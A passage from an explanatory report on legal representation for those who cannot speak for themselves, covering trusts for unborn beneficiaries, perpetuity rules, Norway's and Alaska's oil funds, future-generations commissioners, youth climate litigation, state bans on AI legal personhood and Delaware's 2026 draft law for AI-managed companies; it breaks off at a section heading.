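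How existing rights were treated probably matters more than any of this. Mining companies lost their permits under the Los Cedros ruling, whereas the Whanganui act took no private land and cancelled no water consents. Taxpayers covered most of the direct cost. So far the river has gained better representation and money for restoration, but the power scheme still diverts its headwaters.

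## People not yet born: trusts, public funds, commissioners and courts

The Whanganui River's guardian can inspect the river, but nobody can examine or question a person who will be born in 2080, or know who that person will be. Even so, English law has for centuries protected property for people who do not yet exist. More recently, governments have set up savings funds and commissioners for future generations, and campaigners have sued on their behalf. The private trust is the oldest of these devices and the most dependable, because it concerns known property and a family defined in writing.

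### Property for children who may never exist

Suppose a grandmother leaves £600,000 in trust. Her daughter receives the income for life, and the capital then goes to the daughter's children in equal shares. The daughter has one child, who will take everything unless a sibling is born. That possible sibling is not a legal person and owns nothing, but the trustees must keep the capital intact for all the daughter's children, including any born later. A second child born ten years later automatically takes a half share. This works because the will can describe its beneficiaries without naming them.

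If every beneficiary of an English trust is an adult and they all agree, they can end the trust and divide the property. Unborn beneficiaries cannot agree to changes the living family wants, so the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* lets a court consent on behalf of "any person unborn", but only if the change would benefit that person. A better expected payout isn't always enough. In *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts*, a 1964 case, the judge said that a court should also ask whether competent and reasonable people in the beneficiaries' position would accept the bargain.

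In disputes about a trust, a dead person's estate or the meaning of a document, the English court rules in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 19* also allow a judge to appoint a representative for people who are unborn or impossible to trace. The representative cannot settle the case without the court's approval, and the settlement must benefit everyone represented. The judgment normally binds them all, including those born later.

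A dispute over the Longleat estate in 2026 shows how this works. The Marquess of Bath's family trusts define words like "son" as the law did before 1970. They may therefore exclude his second son, Henry, who is the genetic child of the marquess and his wife but was born to an American surrogate. The trustees wanted to give the marquess a power to add Henry and his descendants later, which could leave less for the elder son, more distant relatives and any other children the marquess might have.

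The trustees asked the High Court to approve the plan and to appoint someone to oppose it. No relative was suitable, because the parents wanted the plan to succeed, the marquess's sister was in a difficult position, and the other adults were remote. In *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn*, the judge, Matthews (2026), appointed an independent solicitor, Caroline Miller. Her barrister argued that the trustees could use this power only to benefit Henry's father, whereas the plan would really benefit Henry. Matthews (2026) approved the plan in a second judgment in May, rejecting the argument because a father benefits when the family trusts can provide for his son.

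The unborn children lost, but they had an advocate with no stake in the result. The beneficiaries ultimately pay for such applications, which Matthews expected to become more expensive because recent case law requires trustees to take extra care.

American states offer a method with lower legal fees. In Florida, a parent can represent and bind an unborn child, as long as their interests don't conflict. PTM Legal's *Fla. Stat. § 736.0303* explains that since 2022 the parent can also bind that child's own unborn descendants. Maine lets a court appoint a representative, who may consider the general benefit to living members of the family, according to the Maine Legislature's *Appointment of representative*. However, this method also makes it easier for the living to decide in their own favour.

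### Why the dead may not bind the living for ever

Trusts that protect unborn people can also restrict them too much. If a landowner could tie up an estate for 500 years, later generations could not sell it, divide it or put it to a new use. From the end of the seventeenth century, English judges limited this power through the rule against perpetuities. In John Chipman Gray's version, the best known, an interest in property is valid only if it is certain to vest (become someone's definite entitlement) or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift was made.

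The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), the official notes on the current English statute, illustrates the rule with two gifts in a will:

- A gift to the first of A's children to reach 21 is valid. A can have no more children after dying, so any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of A's death.
- A gift to the first of A's children to become a doctor is void if none of them is one yet. A child might qualify at 40, long after the period has ended.

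The second result is harsh, since a child of A might well qualify in time. A 1964 reform let the family wait and see whether that happened. For most new trusts, the 2009 act replaced the old period with a fixed 125 years.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left more than £600,000 and ordered his trustees to add the income to the capital until every descendant alive at his death had died. Those descendants would get nothing from the fund, and later ones would share a fortune that contemporaries estimated at more than £14 million. The courts upheld the will, but Parliament restricted such accumulation for later trusts because it feared that private hoards might one day threaten the independence of the state. Thellusson's fund never reached that size, because mismanagement and six decades of intermittent litigation used up most of the growth. In 2009 Parliament lifted the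 restriction for all trusts except charitable ones.

Many American states have gone much further. Waggoner's *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (2014) traces the change to a 1986 federal tax exemption. Congress put no time limit on the exemption because it assumed state perpetuity rules would supply one. Banks and estate lawyers then lobbied the states to drop their rules. By 2014, 19 states and the District of Columbia allowed trusts to last forever, and others allowed terms of up to 1,000 years. About $100 billion had moved into the permissive states by 2003. In 2025, Minnesota replaced its 90-year limit with a 500-year limit for new trusts (Minnesota Legislature, *Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities*).

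Waggoner calculates what such a trust would look like if each couple had two children and no descendants married each other:

| Years after the trust begins | Living beneficiaries |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 450 |
| 250 | more than 7,000 |
| 350 | about 114,500 |

Each of them could sue the trustee. Most would be strangers to one another, and after about 300 years they would be no more closely related to the founder than to a random member of the public. Other taxpayers would pay for the exemption throughout. The old rule cancelled some gifts to very remote descendants, but it let the generations in between decide for themselves, which was probably better for most people it affected.

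### Norway's fund and Alaska's

Public funds apply the same idea to a whole population. Norway and Alaska both save part of their oil income, because the oil will run out and later residents will have no share of it otherwise. The two funds have different safeguards:

| | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Alaska Permanent Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money? | The state. The finance ministry sets the terms and the central bank invests it | The state. A state-owned corporation invests it |
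| What may be spent? | Over time, about 3% of the fund a year | Up to 5% of its average recent value, from earnings only |
| Who receives it? | The national budget | The state budget and, through a yearly dividend, residents |
| Who can change the rule? | A simple majority in parliament | The legislature for the 5% limit; two-thirds of each house plus the voters for the protected principal |

The Norwegian government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020) states that oil wealth should benefit "both current and future generations". Money can leave the fund only for the national budget, and only by a vote of parliament. The government may not borrow to finance its budget while the fund holds capital. Without that ban, politicians could leave the fund untouched and pass on an equally large debt.

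The 3% figure is a political guideline, not part of the act, and it follows the return the government expects after inflation. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the expected return was 4% when the guideline began in 2001, and the government cut it to 3% starting with the 2018 budget. Governments can spend more in a recession, but recent ones have stayed below the guideline. The Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts spending at 2.6% of the fund in 2025 and 2.7% in 2026.

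Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported that the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner in 2027. A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The total is again about 2.7% of the fund, which Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku* valued at almost 23 trillion kroner. Each percentage point of the fund that Norwegians leave unspent means roughly 230 billion kroner a year less for public services or tax cuts. Living Norwegians accept this burden by voting for parties that keep the guideline.

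Alaska relies more on its constitution, which since 1976 has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund and has barred the legislature from spending the principal. The legislature can spend the earnings by an ordinary vote, but a 2018 law limits the yearly withdrawal. Residents have received a cash dividend since 1982. When the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend in 2016, a state senator and two former senators sued. Alaska's supreme court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature and the governor. The principal, which is kept for future Alaskans, therefore has stronger legal protection than the dividend paid to living ones. Inflation still erodes the principal unless the legislature chooses to top it up.

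A spending rule can also fail without anyone breaking it. Suppose a fund of 100 earns 2% a year after inflation and pays out 3% of its value at the end of each year. After 30 years it holds 100 × (1.02 × 0.97)³⁰, or about 73, and the yearly payment has fallen from 3.06 to 2.25. A 4% payout would leave about 53. The people who lose most are those who enter the workforce around year 30, and they had no vote when the legislature chose the percentage. Alaska's fund needs a return of roughly 5% after inflation to keep its value, which is a demanding target.

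Neither fund gives future people standing. Under Norway's act, the fund itself cannot hold rights, sue or be sued. New Zealand's river fund, by contrast, belongs to a legal person whose guardian can go to court. If the Norwegian parliament voted to spend the entire fund next year, no representative of people born in 2060 could ask a judge to stop it. Norway's fund has grown anyway, and the IMF put it at about 490% of the country's mainland economy in 2024. But Norway had high oil income, a well-run state and broad agreement between its parties, so its success is weak evidence that a fund would survive elsewhere without enforceable rights.

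### Commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales

A fund protects money, but most decisions that affect future people concern roads, pollution, schools or debt. Several parliaments have appointed an official to speak for future people in such decisions.

| | Main powers | Resources | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001–2006 | Demand information from ministries; ask for time to comment on bills | A small unit inside parliament | Parliament named no successor and abolished the post in 2010 |
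| Hungary, 2008–2011 | Investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, take part in court cases | Its own office, with about 35 staff | Parliament merged it into the general ombudsman's office |
| Hungary, from 2012 | Advise the chief ombudsman and propose investigations | A share of that office | The post continued with less independence |
| Wales, from 2016 | Advise, review public bodies and make recommendations | About £1.6 million a year | A second commissioner took office in 2023 |

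Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could ask a parliamentary committee for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, though he could not veto it. A delay can kill a bill near the end of a session or force its sponsors to negotiate. Members of parliament came to resent this. Some complained about the cost, and others thought the commissioner had too much power to interfere in their work.

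Hungary's first commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had the strongest investigative powers of the three. His office took complaints from the public, so many of its cases came from living residents with local grievances. In 2012 a new constitution made the commissioner a deputy to a single ombudsman. The deputy could still recommend a case to the ombudsman but no longer controlled what happened to it.

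Hungary's new constitution kept a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations, and courts can enforce it. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that duty to strike down a bill that would have let people drill wells without a permit. The president had referred the bill to the court. A clear duty that a powerful official can ask judges to enforce may therefore protect future generations better than a specialist who can only advise.

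The three cases are consistent with the idea that parliaments tolerate only weak commissioners, but they don't prove it. Hungary's government merged its other specialist ombudsmen at the same time and was weakening many independent bodies, so hostility to this one office can't explain the whole change.

### The Welsh duty and the M4 relief road

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 places its main duty on public bodies, 44 at first and now 56, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It must also consider long-term needs alongside present ones. The Future Generations Commissioner can review a body's performance and make recommendations. The body must publish a response, and it must follow the recommendations unless it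 has a good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting its objectives. The commissioner cannot fine anyone or cancel a decision. The office costs about 50 pence a year for each resident of Wales.

The best-known test of the act was the M4 relief road, a proposed 14-mile motorway south of Newport that would have crossed protected wetlands and cost about £1.4 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, told a public inquiry that the plan did not meet the needs of future generations. The Welsh Government's lawyers replied that it complied with the act. The inspector recommended building the road, but First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in June 2019.

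Drakeford thought the road too expensive, given the other demands on the budget. He added that he would have refused it even with the money available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the wetlands. The first reason would have been enough without the act. The second is close to the act's purpose, but a minister could have weighed the wetlands the same way under ordinary planning law. The inspector and Drakeford also reached opposite conclusions under the act, so it can't have dictated the result. At most, the act and the commissioner made a refusal easier to defend.

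Later decisions are better evidence of influence. The Welsh Government froze new road schemes in 2021, asked a panel to review them, and announced in 2023 that only 15 of 59 would go ahead. Climate targets and a shortage of money also contributed, but a change across dozens of projects is harder to attribute to one minister's preferences.

Auditors have been less impressed. The act requires the Auditor General for Wales to examine every public body it covers. In the first report on these examinations, in 2020, the Auditor General found that bodies were applying the act but had to work harder on long-term planning and prevention. In the second, in April 2025, the Auditor General concluded that the act was making a difference but not driving the intended change across the whole system. Ten years after the act passed, officials who supported its aims were still asking public bodies to meet its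 original requirements. In a report that spring, the commissioner asked for protected budgets for prevention, and a committee of the Welsh parliament began a formal review of the act the same year.

Residents can do little to force them to comply. In 2019 campaigners against the closure of a school near Port Talbot relied partly on the act. A High Court judge refused to let that argument proceed and called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The Welsh duty survives partly because hardly anyone can enforce it, whereas Toledo's lake amendment was struck down for vagueness because anyone could. Like Britain's committee on animal welfare, the commissioner can require a response to advice but cannot make anyone follow it.

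### Living children and unborn plaintiffs

Climate suits by young people are legally different from suits on behalf of future generations, although news reports often describe the first as the second. A ten-year-old plaintiff can describe an injury and may still be alive in 2100. Her parent or another adult conducts the case, as for any other child. A suit for the unborn requires a court to accept that people who don't yet exist can have a claim and that a particular volunteer may bring it. Courts have decided most of the successful cases on the rights of living people.

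The famous exception is *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), in the Philippines. A group of children, acting through their parents, sued to cancel all the country's timber licences. They said they represented their own generation and "generations yet unborn". A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it and held that the children could sue for both groups, reasoning that each generation has a duty to the next to preserve nature.

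This was less of a breakthrough than it seems. The children already had standing in their own right, so the case would have gone ahead even if the Court had never mentioned the unborn. The ruling also only allowed a trial, and the case never produced an order cancelling a licence. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has called it a pyrrhic victory. Logging did decline in the Philippines, but mainly because the government let licences expire and restricted new ones.

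Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a stronger result in 2021 by a narrower route. A 2019 law required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, and left most of the rules for later years undecided. Government advisers had estimated that from 2020 Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total and still do its part to limit warming. The law would have let the country use up most of that by 2030. The court reasoned in three steps:

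1. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so a limit on emissions is a limit on freedom.
2. If Germany used most of its budget before 2030, the cuts after that date would have to be drastic.
3. The young plaintiffs would live through those cuts, so the law already threatened their own freedom.

The court expressly denied that unborn people have basic rights today. Germany's constitution does require the state to protect the environment for future generations, but the court read this duty as giving no individual a right to sue. Living plaintiffs could invoke it only because the law also affected their own rights. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. These changes will benefit people born in 2040 as much as the plaintiffs.

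The German approach also avoids a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A major policy changes where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Someone born in 2080 under a bad climate policy could not complain that a better one would have improved her life, because under the better policy she would probably not have existed. Under the German approach, the state owes its duty to future people in general, whoever they turn out to be. A trust for "my grandchildren" avoids the puzzle in the same way.

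In *Held v. Montana*, 16 plaintiffs aged 2 to 18 sued the state under its constitution, which promises "a clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations. Montana had forbidden its agencies to consider greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as mines and power plants. The plaintiffs won at trial in 2023, and Montana's Supreme Court upheld the result six to one in December 2024. The court relied on harm to the plaintiffs themselves, including harm from wildfire smoke and shrinking rivers. The ruling did not order the state to cut emissions or refuse any permit. In 2025 the legislature rewrote the review law so that agencies must assess some emissions but cannot reject a project because of what they find.

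*Juliana v. United States* was the most direct American attempt to bring unborn people into court. The plaintiffs included 21 young people and "future generations", whose guardian was the climate scientist James Hansen. They asked for a federal plan to phase out fossil fuels. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of the young plaintiffs had shown injury and causation. But it ruled against them two to one, holding that courts could not redress the injury because judges could not design and supervise such a plan. It therefore did not decide whether Hansen could represent future generations. The case ended without a trial in March 2025, after almost ten years of litigation, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

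### Who checks the representative?

Adults can dismiss a bad lawyer or vote out a bad politician, but a person born in 2080 cannot correct someone who claims to speak for her in 2026. Her representative could be lazy or present his own politics as her interests. Howe thought that future generations would not want a motorway. A business group might say that they would want the jobs and faster journeys, and neither side could ask them.

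In trust law, a judge does the checking. In the Longleat case, the judge chose a representative with no personal stake, heard arguments from both sides and decided for himself. This worked because the question was narrow. More money for one branch of the family usually means less for another, so the judge could tell what Miller's side stood to lose. Some beneficiaries can also sue later, because in England the usual six-year limit for suing a trustee doesn't start for people with a future interest until they become entitled to the property. A trustee who wastes the fund today may be sued by someone who isn't born yet, unless a court approved the decision at the time.

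None of this helps much with a motorway or a climate target, which affect millions of people who will disagree with each other. Supporters of commissioners reply that governments already make these decisions for people who cannot vote on them, so removing the commissioner would give the unborn no more control and would only remove a person whose job is to think about them. That is a good argument for an official who advises, but a weaker one for an official who can block a bill, because lawmakers can ignore bad advice, while a mistaken veto harms people alive now.

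Those costs matter because a representative of the unborn has no reason to count them. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, people in 60 years will be about 2.4 times as rich as people today. Asking a poor family now to save money for those richer people is hard to justify. It is easier to justify protecting things that later wealth can't buy back, such as an endangered species or a stable climate. The German court's reasoning about a limited carbon budget is closer to this second case.

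Courts must also decide whether a defeat should bind the unborn. In a 2014 case about a US Navy ship that had run aground on a Philippine reef, Justice Marvic Leonen urged his court to reconsider *Oposa* for this reason. If volunteers can sue for future generations, he warned, they can also lose for them, with arguments that those generations never chose. But if such judgments bound only the living, a mining company that won its case could face the same claim from one volunteer after another. Under trust law, judgments can bind the unborn because the court has approved their representative and heard the other side. Most climate plaintiffs have avoided the issue by suing on their own behalf.

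## Proposals and bans on legal personhood for AI, 2017 to 2026

The best-known proposal to make AI systems legal persons came from the European Parliament in 2017. Its aim was to compensate people injured by robots, whereas campaigners for animals, rivers and unborn people want the law to protect those they speak for. The Parliament abandoned the proposal in 2020. Since 2022, four American states have passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood.

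No court or country has clearly recognised an AI system as a person, according to Liebman. The one doubtful case is Saudi Arabia, which announced at a technology conference in 2017 that a robot named Sophia was now a citizen, but never published a document to confirm it.

### "Electronic persons" in Europe

Suppose a care robot keeps learning after its sale and drops a patient. Under the EU's product liability law of 1985, the patient had to prove that the robot was defective. The maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on sale. If the defect arose from what the robot learned in the patient's home, the patient might have had no one to claim compensation from.

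In February 2017 the Parliament voted 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several remedies:

- compulsory insurance for robots, like that for cars
- a fund to pay for harm that no insurance covers
- limited liability for makers, owners and users who contribute to such a fund
- a register that links each robot to its fund
- in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause"

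The last item got most of the attention, although it would have done the least by itself. An electronic person without money could not pay damages, so the patient would still depend on the insurance or the fund. Once those exist, an insurer can pay the patient whether or not the robot is a legal person.

An EU advisory committee objected in May 2017 that makers would take less care if the robot were liable for its mistakes. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) notes that others warned of "unaccountable" legal persons. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a robot with a human's status would acquire human rights, and that companies and trusts depend on humans to run them.

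The point about companies and trusts shows only that a robot would need a human representative, as a river does. The objection about incentives is stronger, because a robot maker could limit its liability by leaving each robot to pay its own debts, much as William Carlton did by dividing his New York taxis among ten companies with little insurance.

By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind. It voted 626 to 25 for a resolution declaring that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The Parliament also wanted operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance and to pay for harm even when they were not at fault, up to €2 million for deaths and injuries. The EU never adopted that rule, but its new product liability law covers software and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. The law applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026,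 and should help the care robot's patient without making the robot a legal person.

In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor conclude that EU rules on data, liability and security generally resist personhood for AI. They also think courts anywhere are unlikely to grant it unless a legislature acts first.

### Companies with no human members

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software may not need personhood because it can control a company. His argument relies on the American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in a private contract, the operating agreement.

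In Bayern's simplest version, a programmer forms an LLC, writes an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern thought the operating agreement could waive this rule. Matthew Scherer studied the model statute and New York's law and concluded in 2018 that the plan would fail.

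Bayern's second version avoids the problem:

1. The programmer forms two LLCs, A and B, and both operating agreements require the company to follow the program's decisions.
2. A becomes a member of B, and B becomes a member of A.
3. The programmer resigns from both.

Each company still has the other as a member. The program owns nothing and has no rights, but it controls two legal persons that can own property, make contracts and sue. Scherer accepted that this loophole could give software the functional equivalent of personhood.

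In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki took the loophole seriously and thought it dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for incorporation business. But American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it, and a judge might treat the circular ownership as a sham. No such company seems to have tested the argument in court. A Delaware draft law of 2026 would make the loophole unnecessary by creating the AIC, a business entity that an AI agent would manage.

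### Two bans and a definition

Idaho's two-sentence statute of 2022, which Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) reproduces, bars granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. It preserves the status of cities, companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, left out that second provision and the word "nonhuman" in her first draft. Read literally, the draft denied personhood to humans because they are animals, and she replaced it within a week.

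The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) is more detailed. It lists eleven categories excluded from legal personhood, including AI, land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The law forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognise personhood in them, and the term includes courts, city councils and the state legislature. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so an AI system in Utah can have neither a human's legal status nor a company's.

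North Dakota's law of 2023 began as a similar ban, which would also have covered companies and government bodies. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for the state's statutes, which includes individuals, organisations and governments, and excludes environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects. Liebman doesn't count this as a nonpersonhood statute, because it only defines a word. If a North Dakota law lets "any person" sue, a judge must interpret it as excluding AI. But the definition doesn't forbid anyone to create a new status for AI under another name.

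### Why legislators acted

AI was a minor topic in the first debates. Nichols told Idaho's senators that farming businesses had brought the issue to her because they feared personhood for livestock. The Idaho Freedom Foundation supported her bill as a defence of the right to own animals, natural resources and technology. In Utah, where campaigners wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon.

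Some of the evidence was wrong. Nichols said that a planned robot brothel in Texas had been about to give its machines workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and Houston had banned the business. Nichols also said that an orangutan had kept her legal personhood when she moved from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeals court had already set aside the part of the ruling that made her a legal person.

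Liebman mainly criticizes the laws for denying personhood to animals, nature and AI while preserving it for companies, the most familiar nonhuman persons. Brooks said his bill identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", although Utah law also treats companies as persons. Idaho senator Michelle Stennett raised the same inconsistency, and Nichols answered only that companies would keep their status. Liebman concludes that the sponsors were defending human supremacy and business interests, not applying any theory of personhood.

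He is right that the sponsors confused "person" with "human", but the exception for companies has a better defence than the one they gave. A company has owners and managers whom a court can question, fine or sometimes jail, and it has property to pay its debts. An AI system has no property, and its maker might welcome the chance to blame it. This defence works badly for a company controlled by software, a case the Idaho and Utah laws do not mention.

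Human accountability became the main argument once legislators turned to AI itself. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop people from blaming technology for unlawful acts, according to Morgan's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bills preventing AI from obtaining "personhood status"* (2026). He told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited attempts to run chatbots for public office, companies that appointed robots as chief executives, and suicides among people attached to AI companions.

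The worry about blame is reasonable. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Straight Arrow News that if one legal person owns another, liability doesn't automatically pass to the owner. A company that owned an AI with legal personhood might therefore escape liability for the AI's actions, as a parent company can escape its subsidiary's debts. But a ban on personhood only rules out the AI as a defendant. An injured person must still find a rule that makes the developer or the user liable.

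Supporters of the bans also want elected legislators, not judges, to decide whether AI can be a legal person. American judges make a similar argument when they reject suits brought on behalf of elephants. The history of company rights strengthens this argument. Montana has found it hard to take back a right that the Supreme Court has recognised, whereas a legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote.

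Critics answer that legislators may never get around to repealing a ban. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that none of the laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. It suggests a ten-year expiry date, which would keep the ban in force now and oblige legislators to look at it again. Supporters of the ban would give up little under this proposal. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) favors narrow bans on particular rights, such as voting.

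### Which states have such laws

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, a paper against AI personhood, write that at least four states prohibit it. AI Frontiers also counts four, out of 12 where legislators have introduced bills. Only two of the four forbid personhood outright:

| State | Year | What the law does | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood | AI, animals, nature, objects |
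| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" in state statutes | AI, animals, nature, objects |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise personhood | AI, animals, nature, objects |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Defines "person" in state statutes | AI, software, hardware, machines |

Tennessee's bill originally defined "life", "natural person" and "person". LegiList's *SB 837* records that the senate kept only the definition of "person". The bill became law in April 2026.

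Votes on the first bans split largely along party lines. By Liebman's count, only five Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted against them, and only three Democrats voted for them. The newer bills have attracted more Democrats. FastDemocracy lists a vote of 93 to 2 for Tennessee's bill, and Oklahoma's house passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Liebman's account of the bans as a conservative reaction to animal and environmental campaigns therefore fits the early laws better than the recent ones.

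Oklahoma's bill would also cover animals and nature. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no step after April, and the legislature's session ended in May. Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Wisconsin have also ended their sessions without passing a law, so sponsors there would have to introduce new bills in 2027. Ohio's House Bill 469 expires with the current legislature at the end of December.

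The newest proposal comes from Kentucky, where the legislature next meets in January. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, wants a law stating that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

### What a ban leaves possible

A ban on personhood doesn't prevent a welfare law. Idaho and Utah both punish cruelty to animals, although their bans cover animals as well as AI. Utah representative Norm Thurston supported the ban partly because the state had other ways to protect animals. Either state could likewise forbid people to mistreat an AI system and leave enforcement to prosecutors.

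Some bills would make a law protecting AI welfare harder to justify. Missouri's *HB 1769* would have declared AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. A later legislature could still have protected them, but it would first have had to address that declaration.

A trust for an AI system is probably possible too, if humans run it. Many states let people leave money for a noncharitable purpose, usually for up to 21 years, and name someone to enforce the trust. An owner could use such a trust to pay to keep a model running. The trustee would hold the money, as with a Utah pet trust. The bans would stop the AI system from owning the money, serving as trustee or suing a trustee who wasted it. No court seems to have ruled on such a trust.

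The Idaho and Utah laws clearly stop an AI system from suing in its own name. The definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee have a narrower effect because they govern only the word "person" in statutes, so a judge could in theory still recognise a claim under judge-made law. None of the four laws stops a legislature from creating an ordinary public body or foundation to speak for AI systems, an arrangement Kurki would call indirect personhood.

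Companies run by AI are the largest gap in the bans. In Bayern's design, the company is the legal person, so a ban on personhood for software doesn't obviously apply. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that AI operates. Idaho's clause on existing entities protects business entities that the state recognised before July 2022, but it is unclear whether a new type such as the AIC would qualify.

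Ohio's bill tries to close the gap by barring AI from serving as an officer, director or manager and from holding property, BeInCrypto reports. But a human director could comply by signing whatever the software recommends. Founders could also do as the Danish couple in *Centros* did and incorporate elsewhere, because American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal management.

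The bans also can't bind Congress or future state legislatures. Utah's law bars the state legislature from granting personhood, but a later statute could override it. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged the law in January 2025, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers. A trial judge dismissed the case that May because a court could not decide it, so the judge did not rule on whether legislators may tell judges whom to recognise as a person.

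## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI, 2026

Four American states have excluded AI from legal personhood, but Delaware is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. The Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would itself be the legal person. Its owner would have to keep it funded and be able to switch the agent off, and would get limited liability in return. Two parts of the draft conflict, so it is unclear how much of a large loss the owner could leave victims to bear.

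Delaware's choice would matter far beyond the state. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses have their legal home there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Quinn also describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that AI already partly runs. Since April 2026, an AI agent named Luna has handled the shop's stock, prices and daily operations, and it also hires the staff.

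### How an AIC would work

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2, would allow companies managed by AI (AICs). Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, who would receive the profits and pick an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an agent as software that makes its own decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It could have any lawful purpose except banking, but it would have to stay within a statement of purpose that the member files with the state. The agent and the member would each have to document every action they take in a signed record.

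The draft's company rules would let either a human or a Delaware company be the member of an AIC, but AICs could at first exist only within a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. The trial rules admit only organisations, so a human who wanted an AIC would have to form a company to own it.

The draft would also block the simplest versions of Shawn Bayern's plan for companies without humans. One AIC can't own another, and an AIC without a member must dissolve. Founders could still try to set up two ordinary LLCs that own each other and make one of them the AIC's member. But they would have to name a human contact and disclose the legal record of their key personnel, and the committee running the trial could turn them down.

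A company would enter the trial in four steps:

1. It applies to the committee with a description of the risks to customers and outsiders, a plan for ending the test, proof of its capital and a list of the state rules from which it wants an exemption.
2. The Secretary of State's office reviews the application within 10 business days and consults the agencies that enforce those rules. Each agency can veto an exemption from its own rules.
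3. The committee decides, normally within 30 days.
4. If the committee agrees, the company forms its AIC and has 24 months to finish the test.

The committee has ten voting members. The Secretary of State chairs it, and the attorney general, the chief justice and the head of the state's AI commission also hold seats by virtue of their offices. The governor appoints four others and the Secretary of State appoints two, and both can dismiss their appointees at will. Six votes are enough to admit a company, so the six appointees could do so without the other members. Nobody can appeal the decision. The chief justice's seat is also awkward because disputes over an AIC's transactions would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose rulings are appealed to the chief justice's own court.

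An AIC could test its product only with other organisations. Before dealing with one, it would have to disclose that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it and that the member has limited liability, and it would have to say where to complain. Individuals could not be customers, but an AIC could still harm people who had never seen the disclosure, such as a pedestrian run over by its delivery van.

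### No rights for the AI agent

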